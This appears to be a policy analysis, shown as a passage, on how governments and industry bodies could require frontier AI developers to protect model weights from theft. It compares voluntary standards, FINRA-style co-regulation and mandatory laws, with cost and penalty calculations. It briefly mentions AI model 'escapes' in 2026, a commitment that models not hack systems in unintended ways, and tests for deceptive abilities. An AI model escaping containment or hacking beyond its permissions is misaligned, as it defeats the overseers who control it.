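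This review covers what a model can do, and the order sets no standard for how a developer must protect the weights. The order requires protections against leaks and insiders when the government gets access, though Mondaq notes that officials still had to work out the details. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that holding sensitive information about several developers' models would make federal systems an attractive target. Such a review can therefore increase the risk of theft unless the agencies meet the security standard they would want for developers.

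A national security memorandum signed three days later is closer to the help that Mitch and colleagues recommend. It directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this could include information sharing, joint testing and technical support.

The agencies had until 1 August to design the review. On 5 August, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the framework exempted US models with openly available weights and that the White House had no plans to publish it. The exemption would make sense in a rule against theft, but it is hard to justify in a review of models' hacking ability, because a developer can't withdraw published weights if a danger emerges later.

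#### Whether the review stayed voluntary

A developer can legally decline the review. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, points out that an executive order can't create new compulsory rules unless Congress has already granted the power.

The government had other ways to apply pressure. During the summer, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners and exist independently of the review. OpenAI gave only a restricted group access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks before releasing it more widely. De Mooy describes a process driven by government pressure, without published criteria or deadlines, in which developers probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. Mondaq had predicted that participation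 might become nearly compulsory.

The shutdown shows every developer that officials can halt its business at short notice, which is a strong reason to cooperate with them. It doesn't prove that the government punishes developers that refuse a review. When choosing among the four options, it is still safer to treat the review as formally voluntary but partly compulsory in practice.

Pressure based on unpublished criteria is a poor way to improve security, however. A developer can't tell whether stronger protection for its weights would have kept its models available, so it may put more effort into good relations with officials than into its defences. De Mooy notes that the government has traditionally published the thresholds that trigger export controls, such as the strength of an encryption method, and kept only its testing methods secret. Officials could do the same for AI by publishing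 the capabilities that trigger a review and the security level they expect. They could also set a firm time limit for reviews and give developers a way to appeal.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times).

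The one-page text commits each company to four layers of control: monitoring of its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks that the monitoring works, an independent auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that oversees the results.

None of these layers is a security standard for weights. The accord mentions cybersecurity as one of the areas in which companies should monitor their models' capabilities. It also commits each company to "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. That commitment responds to the escapes of 2026 and supports containment during evaluations, but it doesn't address theft of weights, which none of the four layers mentions.

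The auditor must also assess only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A developer with weak controls that work as designed could therefore pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, and that the companies will meet to develop standards themselves. Basu (2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

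The accord therefore provides one of the four elements of a security regime, a form of verification, but lacks common requirements, enforcement and a public body to run it. It is closer to the status quo than to a government standard. It could still help prepare for one, because an auditor who already had access to a developer's systems could start checking them against a proper standard as soon as it existed. The signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn their commitments into law later.

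### Failures and how to recognise them

Overclaiming is the failure with the strongest evidence. One sign is that nearly every developer reports full compliance soon after the standard appears, even with its most difficult measures. Another is that scores fall sharply when an outsider first checks them. A government can detect overclaiming by thoroughly inspecting a few developers chosen at random, which would show how reliable the other developers' claims are. It should also check what a certificate covers, because a developer can truthfully certify its cloud service while leaving out its training systems.

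A government also has a reason to keep a voluntary standard low, because developers can ignore a demanding one. A lower standard can be a reasonable compromise. If the example developer had to spend 600 a year to meet it, the net cost would be 140, about a quarter of the 573 for the higher standard, and the reduction in expected harm to outsiders would be about 65 percent as large. If federal contracts were worth only 300 a year to the developer, it would adopt the lower standard and refuse the higher one.

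The low standard becomes a bad bargain when officials present it as protection against state attackers, or never raise it. The signs are developers complying without new spending, contested measures disappearing between drafts, no attacker named in the text as one the standard is meant to stop, and a long time without revision. The cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical facilities, for example, went more than a decade without a review or update, and some facilities found it no longer relevant to them. A fixed date for revision would make such neglect easier to spot.

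Finally, some firms may not join. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, and no Chinese developer signed it. A developer that does join can still seek the lowest tier of authorisation for a model that needs the highest.

A single developer that stays out of the scheme can substantially raise the risk of theft. In the example, society would want each developer's yearly risk to be 2.4 percent. If five developers each had that risk, the chance that at least one lost its weights in a given year would be about 12 percent. If one of them stayed out and kept its 7.7 percent risk, the chance would rise to about 16 percent. The increase could be larger if thieves turn to the easiest target. The number of members is therefore a poor measure of the scheme's success. A government should ask which of the most capable models are outside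 the scheme, and whether their developers have given a reason.

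## Co-regulation with an industry body

Co-regulation binds every developer it covers, unlike a voluntary standard. An industry body does much of the regulating, under a government agency that can overrule it. Supporters want to combine the industry's expertise with legal force. Critics expect developers to go on regulating themselves, but with government approval.

### Three precedents

Several American proposals from 2026 copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) does a similar job for the power grid under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

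The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is industry self-regulation, with no government supervisor. Card companies such as Visa and Mastercard set up a council to write it, and their contracts oblige businesses that accept cards to follow it. Few shops could afford to refuse cards, so most have little choice but to accept the standard.

| Design choice | FINRA | NERC | PCI DSS |
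|---|---|---|---|
| Must firms take part? | Yes, by law | Yes, by law since 2005 | Only if they want to handle card payments |
| Who sits on the board? | 12 public governors and 10 from industry | Trustees independent of the power companies | Card companies |
| Who pays? | The industry, through fees | Electricity users, through their suppliers | The industry; firms also pay their own assessors |
| Who approves the rules? | The SEC, which can also rewrite them | FERC, which can send them back | The council |
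| Who inspects? | FINRA's staff | NERC and its regional partners | Assessors and scanning companies that the firm hires; many small firms assess themselves |
| What is the main sanction? | Fines, suspension or a permanent ban | Fines | Fines, or loss of the right to accept cards |
| Who can overrule the body? | The SEC, then the federal courts | FERC, then the federal courts | No public agency |

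### Who has to join

NERC's rules became binding only through a law, but PCI DSS shows that a private company can also impose security rules on others if it controls something they need. Cloud companies could refuse to host developers that lack a security certificate. But the largest cloud companies, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, develop frontier models or have invested in companies that do, so they would be enforcing rules on their own partners and rivals.

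If the law compels developers to join, it must define which developers it covers. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, suggests starting with anyone who maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Only a few models meet that threshold. The supervising agency would control the threshold instead of the industry body, because established developers would otherwise set it in their own favour. The agency could also designate individual companies that had organised themselves to avoid the rules.

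Thomas admits that this threshold measures the scale of training, not what a model can do, and wants a capability test to replace it. A small model with dangerous biological capabilities could fall below the threshold and still be worth stealing.

Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without a vote on them. The law could bar American cloud hosts and resellers from offering foreign models that the body had not certified. This would give the body some control over how Americans use a Chinese model, but its inspectors would still have no access to the servers in China where the weights are stored.

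### Who governs and who pays

FINRA's public governors outnumber its industry governors by two. Thomas recommends a margin of two or three for an AI body, and would let only the board remove board members. The US president can now dismiss the heads of nominally independent agencies, so Thomas wants a private body whose board is independent of politics.

In April, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposed a board seat for every member firm. By July, Thomas preferred that members elect a smaller number of industry governors, which would make it harder for one company to push through rules that hurt its rivals. A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the existing independent governors, and the supervisor could veto the choice.

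Funding is a harder problem, because testing frontier models takes expensive staff and computers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects industry to provide most of the money, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year. A hundred of them would cost $100 million a year, about a third of what the example developer alone spends on security. The industry could easily afford that, but a few large members could use their contributions as leverage.

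Thomas would therefore collect the money from companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers, much as electricity users pay for NERC. The law would set a minimum and a maximum. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose a stricter separation. Industry could pay for shared testing tools but could not fund the work of defining what "safe" means.

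### Who approves the rules

A body that has satisfied its legal minimum has little reason to write more rules. Thomas proposes a supervisor that can ask the body for a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write its own if the body's rule is inadequate. Neither precedent quite provides this. FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular matter, but Thomas says FERC can't impose consequences for a poor response. The SEC can change FINRA's rules directly, though it rarely does.

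FINRA's minor rule changes take effect as soon as it publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Major changes often take a few months. An AI industry body could use the fast route to respond to a newly discovered way of copying weights, and the slow route for costly measures such as rebuilding a data centre.

### Who inspects and punishes

FINRA's own staff examine its members, whereas firms under PCI DSS choose their own scanning companies, including some that have missed known flaws. An industry body for AI should choose the inspector itself, even if the developer pays, so that inspectors don't lose work for being strict.

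In Thomas's design, examiners would audit a developer's practices from training onwards, including for models it uses only internally. Most disputes would end in an agreed correction. The industry body would impose lighter penalties, such as stricter monitoring, while the supervisor would handle large fines and suspensions. A developer could appeal to the body's board, then to the supervisor, and finally to a federal court.

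Appeals are slow, and courts may not let a private body expel a member before its appeal is decided. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) describes how a brokerage firm called Alpine challenged its expulsion from FINRA. At a preliminary stage, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel the firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the merits. An AI developer with a security flaw could likewise keep operating for months while it appealed. The law should let the supervisor order temporary measures during an appeal, such as moving the weights to an isolated network.

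### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a plan for federal regulation in June 2026. They disagreed about who should have the power to stop a release.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines OpenAI's plan clause by clause. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, would test frontier models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead with one if CAISI missed its deadline. Private auditors would check each year whether large developers followed the safety requirements and their own frameworks. Khan points out that because there are only about five frontier developers, government inspectors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

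Anthropic based its proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Under the proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. This is mandatory regulation, and an industry body has no central role in it.

Google copied FINRA's structure and called the result a FARO. In July, Hassabis developed the idea in an essay. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that he wanted a board of technical experts, most of them independent, with seats for industry, government and open-source developers.

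The same week, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to the report, carried by Claims Journal, it was unclear what the regulator would test, who would fund it and how the SEC would supervise it. Thomas notes that the SEC knows how to oversee private regulators but lacks the technical staff and secure facilities to judge cyber or biological threats.

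California's bill SB 813 would have a state commission license private "independent verification organisations" to inspect AI developers. Companies that they verified could gain some protection from lawsuits. Participation would be voluntary, and developers would have no direct role in setting standards. The bill was pending when Thomas described it in April, and the governor reportedly signed a version in September.

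The industry-led certification that Mitch and colleagues sketched for RAND has no state power behind it at all.

| Proposal | What it mainly checks | Who could stop a release | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Severe risks before release; yearly audits | Nobody | Needs an act of Congress |
| Anthropic's framework | Models before release | The government | Its chief executive has published a further plan for legislation |
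| Google's FARO and Hassabis's standards body | Hacking, biological and deceptive abilities before release | The body, once tests become compulsory | Developers are planning a version without the government |
| Treasury plan | Not settled | Not settled | Under White House review in July; a draft order for a federally backed body later stalled |
| SB 813 | Whatever the state's standards require | Nobody | Reportedly signed in September |
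| Industry-led certification | Security of weights | Nobody | A sketch from 2025 |

Only the last of these is designed around theft. Hassabis's plan focuses on what a model can do, so a model could pass every test while its weights sat on a poorly defended server. OpenAI's auditors could look at security through each developer's own framework, but they would hold the developer only to its own promises. Thomas's examiners would see far more of a developer's work, though his two articles don't discuss stolen weights either. A law based on any of these plans would need to add a required security level and inspections to check that developers meet it.

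#### A standards authority without the government

Developers already have a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates work on risk. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it, and by April 2026 every major American developer except xAI was a member. That month, Thomas suggested that Congress turn it into the industry body. The Forum lacks the compulsory membership, legal powers and supervisor it would need for that role.

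On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with two of the other founders, Anthropic and Google, on a new standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported soon afterwards that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The details come from unnamed people, and Stan (2026) says in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that The Next Web had not verified them.

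The companies had first wanted federal oversight. According to Stan, that plan failed when a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration. 李's fuller summary of the report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

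SAFA would support outside tests before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and accredit auditors. It would also specify how developers should carry out their existing commitments. The founders had not decided whether SAFA would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. They did not expect Meta or many developers of open models to be part of the first assessments. Stan adds that the plan sets out no enforcement powers.

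Without a supervisor or binding powers, SAFA would be self-regulation by a group, though it could still become the basis for co-regulation, as NERC did. Its remit over "security" might also cover model weights, and its founders could make that clear now by specifying which attackers a member must be able to stop.

The companies that signed the White House accord may need auditors before SAFA can accredit any. At a meeting with officials in early December 2026, they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If SAFA starts after December, each company will already have chosen its own auditor, and SAFA will have to decide whether to reject any of those auditors.

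### What losing a certificate can achieve

Suppose that losing a voluntary scheme's certificate would cost the example developer 140 a year (in millions of dollars, as before), because some business customers insist on it. A standard that requires security spending of *z* has a yearly net cost to the developer of

*z + 1,500 / (1 + 0.01z) − 675*.

The fraction is the loss from theft that the developer still expects. The 675 is the total cost of the developer's preferred policy, which is to spend 287 and accept an expected loss of 387. The developer stays in the scheme only if the net cost is no more than 140, which is the case for spending up to about 600. A standard of 1,125 would have a net cost of 573, so the developer would give up its certificate and go back to spending 287.

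| Yearly value of the certificate | Most spending the body can require | Yearly risk of theft | Expected harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 287 | 7.7% | 3,486 |
| 50 | 454 | 5.4% | 2,438 |
| 140 | 600 | 4.3% | 1,929 |
| 300 | 810 | 3.3% | 1,484 |
| 573 | 1,125 | 2.4% | 1,102 |

These figures assume that inspectors notice every shortfall. If they notice only half, the expected loss from a shortfall falls from 140 to 70, and the most the body can require drops to about 490.

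Some members will also value the certificate more than others. A second developer might be identical except that it sells mostly to consumers and would lose only 50 without a certificate. The body could then require 600 and lose that developer, or require 454 and keep both. The lower standard is better for the public here, because combined expected harm to outsiders is about 4,880 a year instead of 5,410. A voluntary body can therefore have a good reason to settle for a low standard, though it may also have a selfish one, since it depends on its members' fees.

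Compulsory membership removes this choice. A developer that fails its inspection risks a fine or a ban on selling its model, either of which costs much more than losing a certificate. If the penalty were 2,000 and inspectors caught a shortfall one year in three, the expected penalty would be about 667. That is more than 573, so both developers would do better to meet the full standard, and combined harm to outsiders would fall to about 2,200.

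However, compulsion only raises the level of security that the body could enforce. Members who are happy to spend 287 might vote for a rule that requires only 287, so the law would oblige them to do what they already do. Whether the rule gets closer to 1,125 depends on the independent governors and the supervisor.

### Expertise and speed

Developers know their own systems better than officials do, and a private body can pay enough to hire people who understand those systems. According to Thomas, Congress has repeatedly let industry bodies pay such salaries and change their rules quickly, but has never given a direct regulator both freedoms, though in theory it could.

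Frazier doubts that these advantages would last. In the 1930s, the SEC's chairman wanted the stock exchanges to lead while the government kept "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". After self-regulation left gaps, Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975, and the agency came to approve or review many more of the private bodies' decisions. The US Constitution also requires public supervision of any private group to which Congress gives coercive power. Each added approval or appeal makes the industry body slower and more like the agency it was meant to improve on.

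Frazier would split the work among several small private bodies, each overseen by an agency that knows the subject. These bodies would set technical standards and run audits. The government would either make any decision to punish a developer or block a model itself, or promptly review such decisions before they took effect. A body for cyber risks might answer to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which could also reasonably oversee the protection of weights. Frazier acknowledges that developers might look for the most lenient body, so he would have CAISI set a common minimum standard.

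The case for relying on industry expertise is weaker for securing weights than for testing models. Intelligence agencies probably know more than any developer about how a foreign state steals files, and ordinary security auditors are familiar with many of the defences at SL2 and SL3. Model testing is less mature. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no settled science of frontier assessment and recommend certifying a developer's processes instead of a single model at a single point in time. Security inspections already assess processes, so an industry body could start inspecting before it knows how to test models for deception.

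### Capture

The industry body may come to serve the companies it oversees. FINRA's predecessor was involved in a scandal in 1994, when Nasdaq dealers appeared to be keeping their margins wide by avoiding certain prices. The SEC then required more diverse boards, with seats for the public. Nguyen and colleagues see a closer parallel in credit ratings, where bond issuers paid for their own ratings. That arrangement damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis.

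A majority of public governors helps only if they remain independent. Nguyen and colleagues mention concerns about "composition drift" at FINRA, in which public governors acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually shifts its attention away from the public. Limits on the jobs governors can hold before and after they serve would help.

Thomas replies that companies also influence ordinary regulators, usually by lobbying out of public view. A public rulemaking process would bring at least some of that influence into the open. This is a fair response to the claim that only industry bodies suffer from capture, but it doesn't show that the risk is equal, because an ordinary agency doesn't give the companies it regulates seats on its board.

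Smaller companies fear that the largest developers will write rules to shut them out. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Thomas thinks the risk is modest because compliance costs little compared with the billions already needed to train a frontier model. Khan is less sure, and warns that the expense of audits and tests could hold back a start-up when it first reaches the frontier. In the example, the full standard has a net cost of 573 a year, a noticeable expense for a new company.

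### A store of secrets

Like the federal agencies that review models, an industry body with access to every frontier developer would be a prime target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues note that no FINRA examination has produced information that was itself a national security asset, but an AI body's examinations soon would.

Suppose the body held copies of the weights of five developers like the one in the example, with a 1 percent chance each year of having them all stolen. If each theft did the same harm as before, the expected harm to outsiders would be 1 percent of 225,000, or 2,250 a year. That would cancel almost all the benefit of moving one developer from 287 to 1,125. This figure is probably too high, since a thief with five similar models probably wouldn't do five times the damage. Still, there is little reason to take the risk, because inspectors can examine the weights on the developer's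 premises and take away only their findings.

For those findings, Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of secrecy. The public would see a rating, the developer would see the details, and only people with security clearances would see information about dangerous capabilities. They want the rules in place before the first classified discovery, because officials tend to classify more and more without set limits. Security inspections need the same arrangement.

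### A handful of competing members

FINRA can lose one of its 3,000 firms without much trouble. An AI body might have only a dozen members, and a voluntary one would struggle to survive if two or three of the largest left. Even in a compulsory scheme, a government that depends on a developer's models may hesitate to suspend that developer. Fines that rise with the seriousness of the failure are easier to use than suspension. But a supervisor can watch a dozen companies far more closely than 3,000. Thomas notes that the fraudster Bernie Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers.

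Rivals may also help to police one another. In Thomas's view, each developer finds some rules cheaper to follow than its rivals do, so some developer will always want any given rule strictly enforced. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Elon Musk proposed letting competing developers test each other's models before release. A competitor would have the skills and motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them or to learn how the other company's model works. For weights, testing by competitors is plainly a bad idea, and the industry body should use its own inspectors.

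The opposite danger is that rivals are too lenient with one another, since a few companies that meet every month may find that this suits them all. To address this, Thomas proposes a supervisor that can act directly against a member and punish the body for failing to enforce its rules.

Competitors that make joint agreements can also break antitrust law if the agreements restrict competition among them. Congress protected FINRA from this by writing its role into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and warned that they could look like "moat digging". An agreement on how to guard weights is easier to defend than one on when to release models, because it needn't delay any product or affect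 any price. A law could exempt agreements on guarding weights and leave release timing to the supervisor. Thomas suggests that, until such a law exists, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability.

### Signs of failure

The signs that a government standard is too low, such as compliance without new spending, also apply to a standard set by an industry body. The supervisor can ask each developer what it spent on security before and after the rule took effect. In a voluntary scheme, another warning sign is that the body drops a demanding measure from a draft shortly after a large member threatens to leave.

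An industry body with a dozen members might go years without imposing a penalty, either because everyone complies or because its inspectors don't look hard. It should therefore publish how many faults its inspectors found and how quickly developers fixed them. If only newcomers received bad reports, that would suggest the founders are protecting themselves.

Attack tests by the supervisor are a better check on the inspectors. If government testers can use an already well-known weakness to reach the weights of a developer that has just passed inspection, the industry body has the same problem as the payment card scanners.

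The supervisor can fail too. An agency that approves every rule without changes and never asks for a new one may trust the industry too much. If the supervisor takes as long to approve a rule as an ordinary agency would to write one, co-regulation loses its main advantage, and the government might as well regulate directly.

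## Mandatory regulation

A legislature can also put the duty to protect weights directly on developers and give a public authority the power to inspect them. Developers then have no seats on the regulator's board, and they can't escape the rules by leaving a scheme or turning down government contracts. How much safer their weights become depends on five steps: deciding whom the law covers, setting the duty, checking compliance, punishing failures and keeping the rules current.

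The most detailed design is SAFE-AI, which Mitch and colleagues outline for the United States. Congress would turn CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, into a regulator. The president would appoint a five-member board, subject to the Senate's approval, to make the main policy and enforcement decisions.

### Whom the law covers

SAFE-AI would sort developers into three tiers by the number of floating point operations they use to train their models. The thresholds are illustrative.

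| Tier | Training computation | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 10²⁶ | A security plan strong enough to stop state attackers; regular audits; attack tests by government teams; continuous reporting |
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | A security plan that meets a baseline set of controls; yearly audits |
| 3 | Less than 10²³ | Registration of models; the baseline controls, with the developer certifying its own compliance |

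A developer can estimate how much computation a training run will use before the run starts, so it knows in advance whether the law applies. *The Frontier Scenario*, by the US campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is a fictional account of the law the group proposes. In it, a developer plans a training run at four times the legal threshold, and its engineers and lawyers can see, without waiting for an official's decision, that the company must comply.

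The bottom tier of SAFE-AI covers models too weak to need its controls. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about three times as much computation as the tier's upper limit. Read literally, the scheme would require a university group with a much weaker model to register it and adopt baseline controls roughly equivalent to SL3, a level that some frontier developers may not have reached. Such a model is unlikely to be stolen, because better ones can be downloaded for free.

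California and New York have the opposite problem, because they impose their main duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A new company could train a frontier model with investors' money before it sold anything, and a thief could do as much damage with that model's weights as with any other developer's.

Computation is only a rough guide to danger, as Thomas admits about his threshold for an industry body. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal from November, would instead have government agencies define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The US energy department already sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories. A law could use computation to decide who must register and hazard levels to decide how much protection each model needs.

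Thieves can copy a model's weights before anyone has tested what it can do, so the law would have to base the first level of protection on a forecast of its capabilities. The developer could relax its defences if tests later showed the model to be less dangerous than expected, but strengthening them after a theft would be too late.

### What the law requires

SAFE-AI would set the required security level itself. All covered developers would adopt prescriptive controls at about SL3, and those in the top tier would also have to meet outcome-based standards at SL3 to SL4. One such standard would require them to prevent sophisticated state attackers from accessing, copying or altering the weights.

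The laws already on the books demand less. The table compares what they require on the security of weights.

| Law | Duty | Who writes the standard | Verification | Maximum penalty | Start date | Evaluations and internal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with Commitment 6 of its code of practice | "Adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | The Act sets the general duty; the code sets objectives; the developer chooses which attackers to stop, above a minimum | The European Commission can demand documents and test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | Requires evaluations; the code also protects weights before release |
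| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a plan that covers the security of unreleased weights | The developer | Reports to the state; protection for whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | The plan must cover risks from internal use; no rules for containing tests |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | The developer | Reports to a new office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 | Much the same as in California |

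*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer et al., 2026) reports that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois, SB 315.

#### Laws that enforce the developer's own plan

SB 53 requires each developer to follow the security plan it publishes. The example developer could publish a plan that costs $287 million a year, follow it and leave the risk of theft at 7.7 percent. It could also weaken the plan later if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic withdrew its promise of ASL-4 protection almost two months after the law took effect, and the law does not forbid such a change.

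SB 53's reporting rules also have a gap. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model, the developer would probably not have to report it.

Ziosi and colleagues defend the general approach. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early, or act too late if they wait. A law like SB 53 leaves the design of safeguards to the companies, which have most of the expertise, and makes them disclose evidence that can inform stricter rules later. This is a good argument for a first law, but it would be stronger if companies also had to disclose thefts that had not yet hurt anyone.

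California may already be moving away from letting companies set their own standards. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that the state set baseline standards instead. The recommendations also call for independent testing at every stage from training to release, and for state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

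#### The European duty

The EU's law comes closer to setting a level. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its code of practice, and those that don't sign must show it in some other way. Under Measure 6.1 of the code, a signatory names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers it expects. The signatory then adopts the security measures listed in the code or alternatives that achieve the same objectives.

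This minimum resembles SL3, although the code doesn't use RAND's scale. The weak point is the phrase about other expected attackers, because a developer could claim that it doesn't expect a foreign state to target its model. The Commission would have good grounds to reject that claim for a frontier model, but the code doesn't rule it out. The code sensibly exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are free to download.

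### Checking compliance

Under SAFE-AI, developers would report serious security incidents within 72 hours. Every quarter, they would also report lesser incidents, such as attempted break-ins, and how quickly their staff had detected and dealt with them. Inspectors would visit sites, interview staff and compare each security plan with daily practice. Attack testers from the NSA or CISA would try to break in, and employees could report violations to the regulator in confidence.

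The European Commission's powers to enforce the duties on frontier models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it began that month by requesting information on security practices. Written answers, like attestation, mostly give the developer's own account, although the Commission can fine a developer for misleading answers. The Commission can also test a model, but this shows what the model can do and gives little evidence of whether a spy could reach its weights. Checking that requires examining the developer's buildings, computers and staff procedures.

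Experienced auditors are scarce too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that outsiders lack reliable ways to check developers' claims about safety and security. Even after a legislature grants inspection powers, the regulator may need years to learn how to use them.

#### Staff

When the number of investigators enforcing HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, had fallen to 60, each was responsible for about 17,000 organisations. Public exposure partly made up for this, because the health department lists every breach that affects more than 500 people on a website that critics call the "wall of shame". Such a list would help less with model weights, because a skilled theft may go undetected and therefore unreported.

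Nuclear security is much stricter. An American nuclear plant needs an operating licence, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can suspend or revoke. The NRC stations inspectors at the plants. At least once every three years, it also stages a mock attack at each plant, in which a trained team tries to reach vital equipment. Plant operators pay most of the NRC's costs through fees.

Yet even the NRC doesn't require nuclear plants to defend themselves against an attack by an enemy state. A law that required SL4 would therefore make AI developers defend against a class of attacker that nuclear operators may leave to the armed forces. That is a reason to combine such a law with government help.

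Several proposals would place inspectors inside AI companies permanently. In the fictional scenario from Americans for Responsible Innovation, each of the 12 covered developers has a resident team of 10 to 12 federal examiners. They know the company well enough to notice when a safety evaluation that used to take six weeks takes two. They might also notice if managers began automatically approving every request for access to the weights. But examiners who work beside the same people for years may become too sympathetic to them, so the regulator should rotate examiners between companies.

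Twelve such teams would need up to 144 people. At $1 million a year each, Thomas's figure for a good AI engineer, they would cost $144 million a year. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the US testing centre now receives about $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That would pay for about one team. Still, 144 million is small next to the 2,383 million a year by which expected harm to outsiders would fall if just the example developer were brought up to the best standard for society.

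### Making penalties large enough

Meeting that standard has a net cost to the example developer of 573 a year (in millions of dollars, as before). It will skimp unless the penalty it expects is larger than that. If *F* is the largest possible fine, the yearly chance of being caught and paying it in full must exceed

*573 / F*.

Suppose the developer's worldwide turnover is $47 billion a year.

| Limit on the fine | Largest fine | Chance needed |
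|---|---|---|
| 4% of turnover, as in EU data protection law | 1,880 | 30% |
| 3% of turnover, as in the EU AI Act | 1,410 | 41% |
| 2% of turnover, a cap suggested for SAFE-AI | 940 | 61% |
| A single fine of 1, as in SB 53 | 1 | No chance is high enough |

Regular attack tests could provide the 41 percent yearly chance of detection needed to deter a developer facing the EU's maximum fine. If a regulator ran two independent tests a year, each with a one-in-four chance of exposing the shortfall, it would have about a 44 percent chance of catching the developer that year. But authorities seldom impose the maximum. If the developer expected to pay only half of it, the chance of detection would have to exceed 81 percent. Infrequent inspections would also weaken deterrence. A regulator that inspected once in three years and imposed a single maximum fine would take 1,410 from a developer that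 had saved 1,719.

The EU's fine works much better for a moderate standard. If the law required spending of 600 a year, the net cost would be only 140, and a 10 percent chance of a full fine would be enough.

California's limit would be too low even if a court treated every day of neglect as a separate violation, because a full year would count as only 365 violations. But raising the limit would achieve little as long as developers write their own plans.

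#### Fines after a chance to correct

SAFE-AI's penalties would start at $100,000 for violations such as late reports and rise to $10 million for repeatedly failing to put core controls in place. For the worst violations, the fine would begin at $10 million and grow by, for example, $5 million a day. But a developer would pay only if it failed to carry out a correction plan on time, typically within 30 days for critical problems and 90 days for moderate ones.

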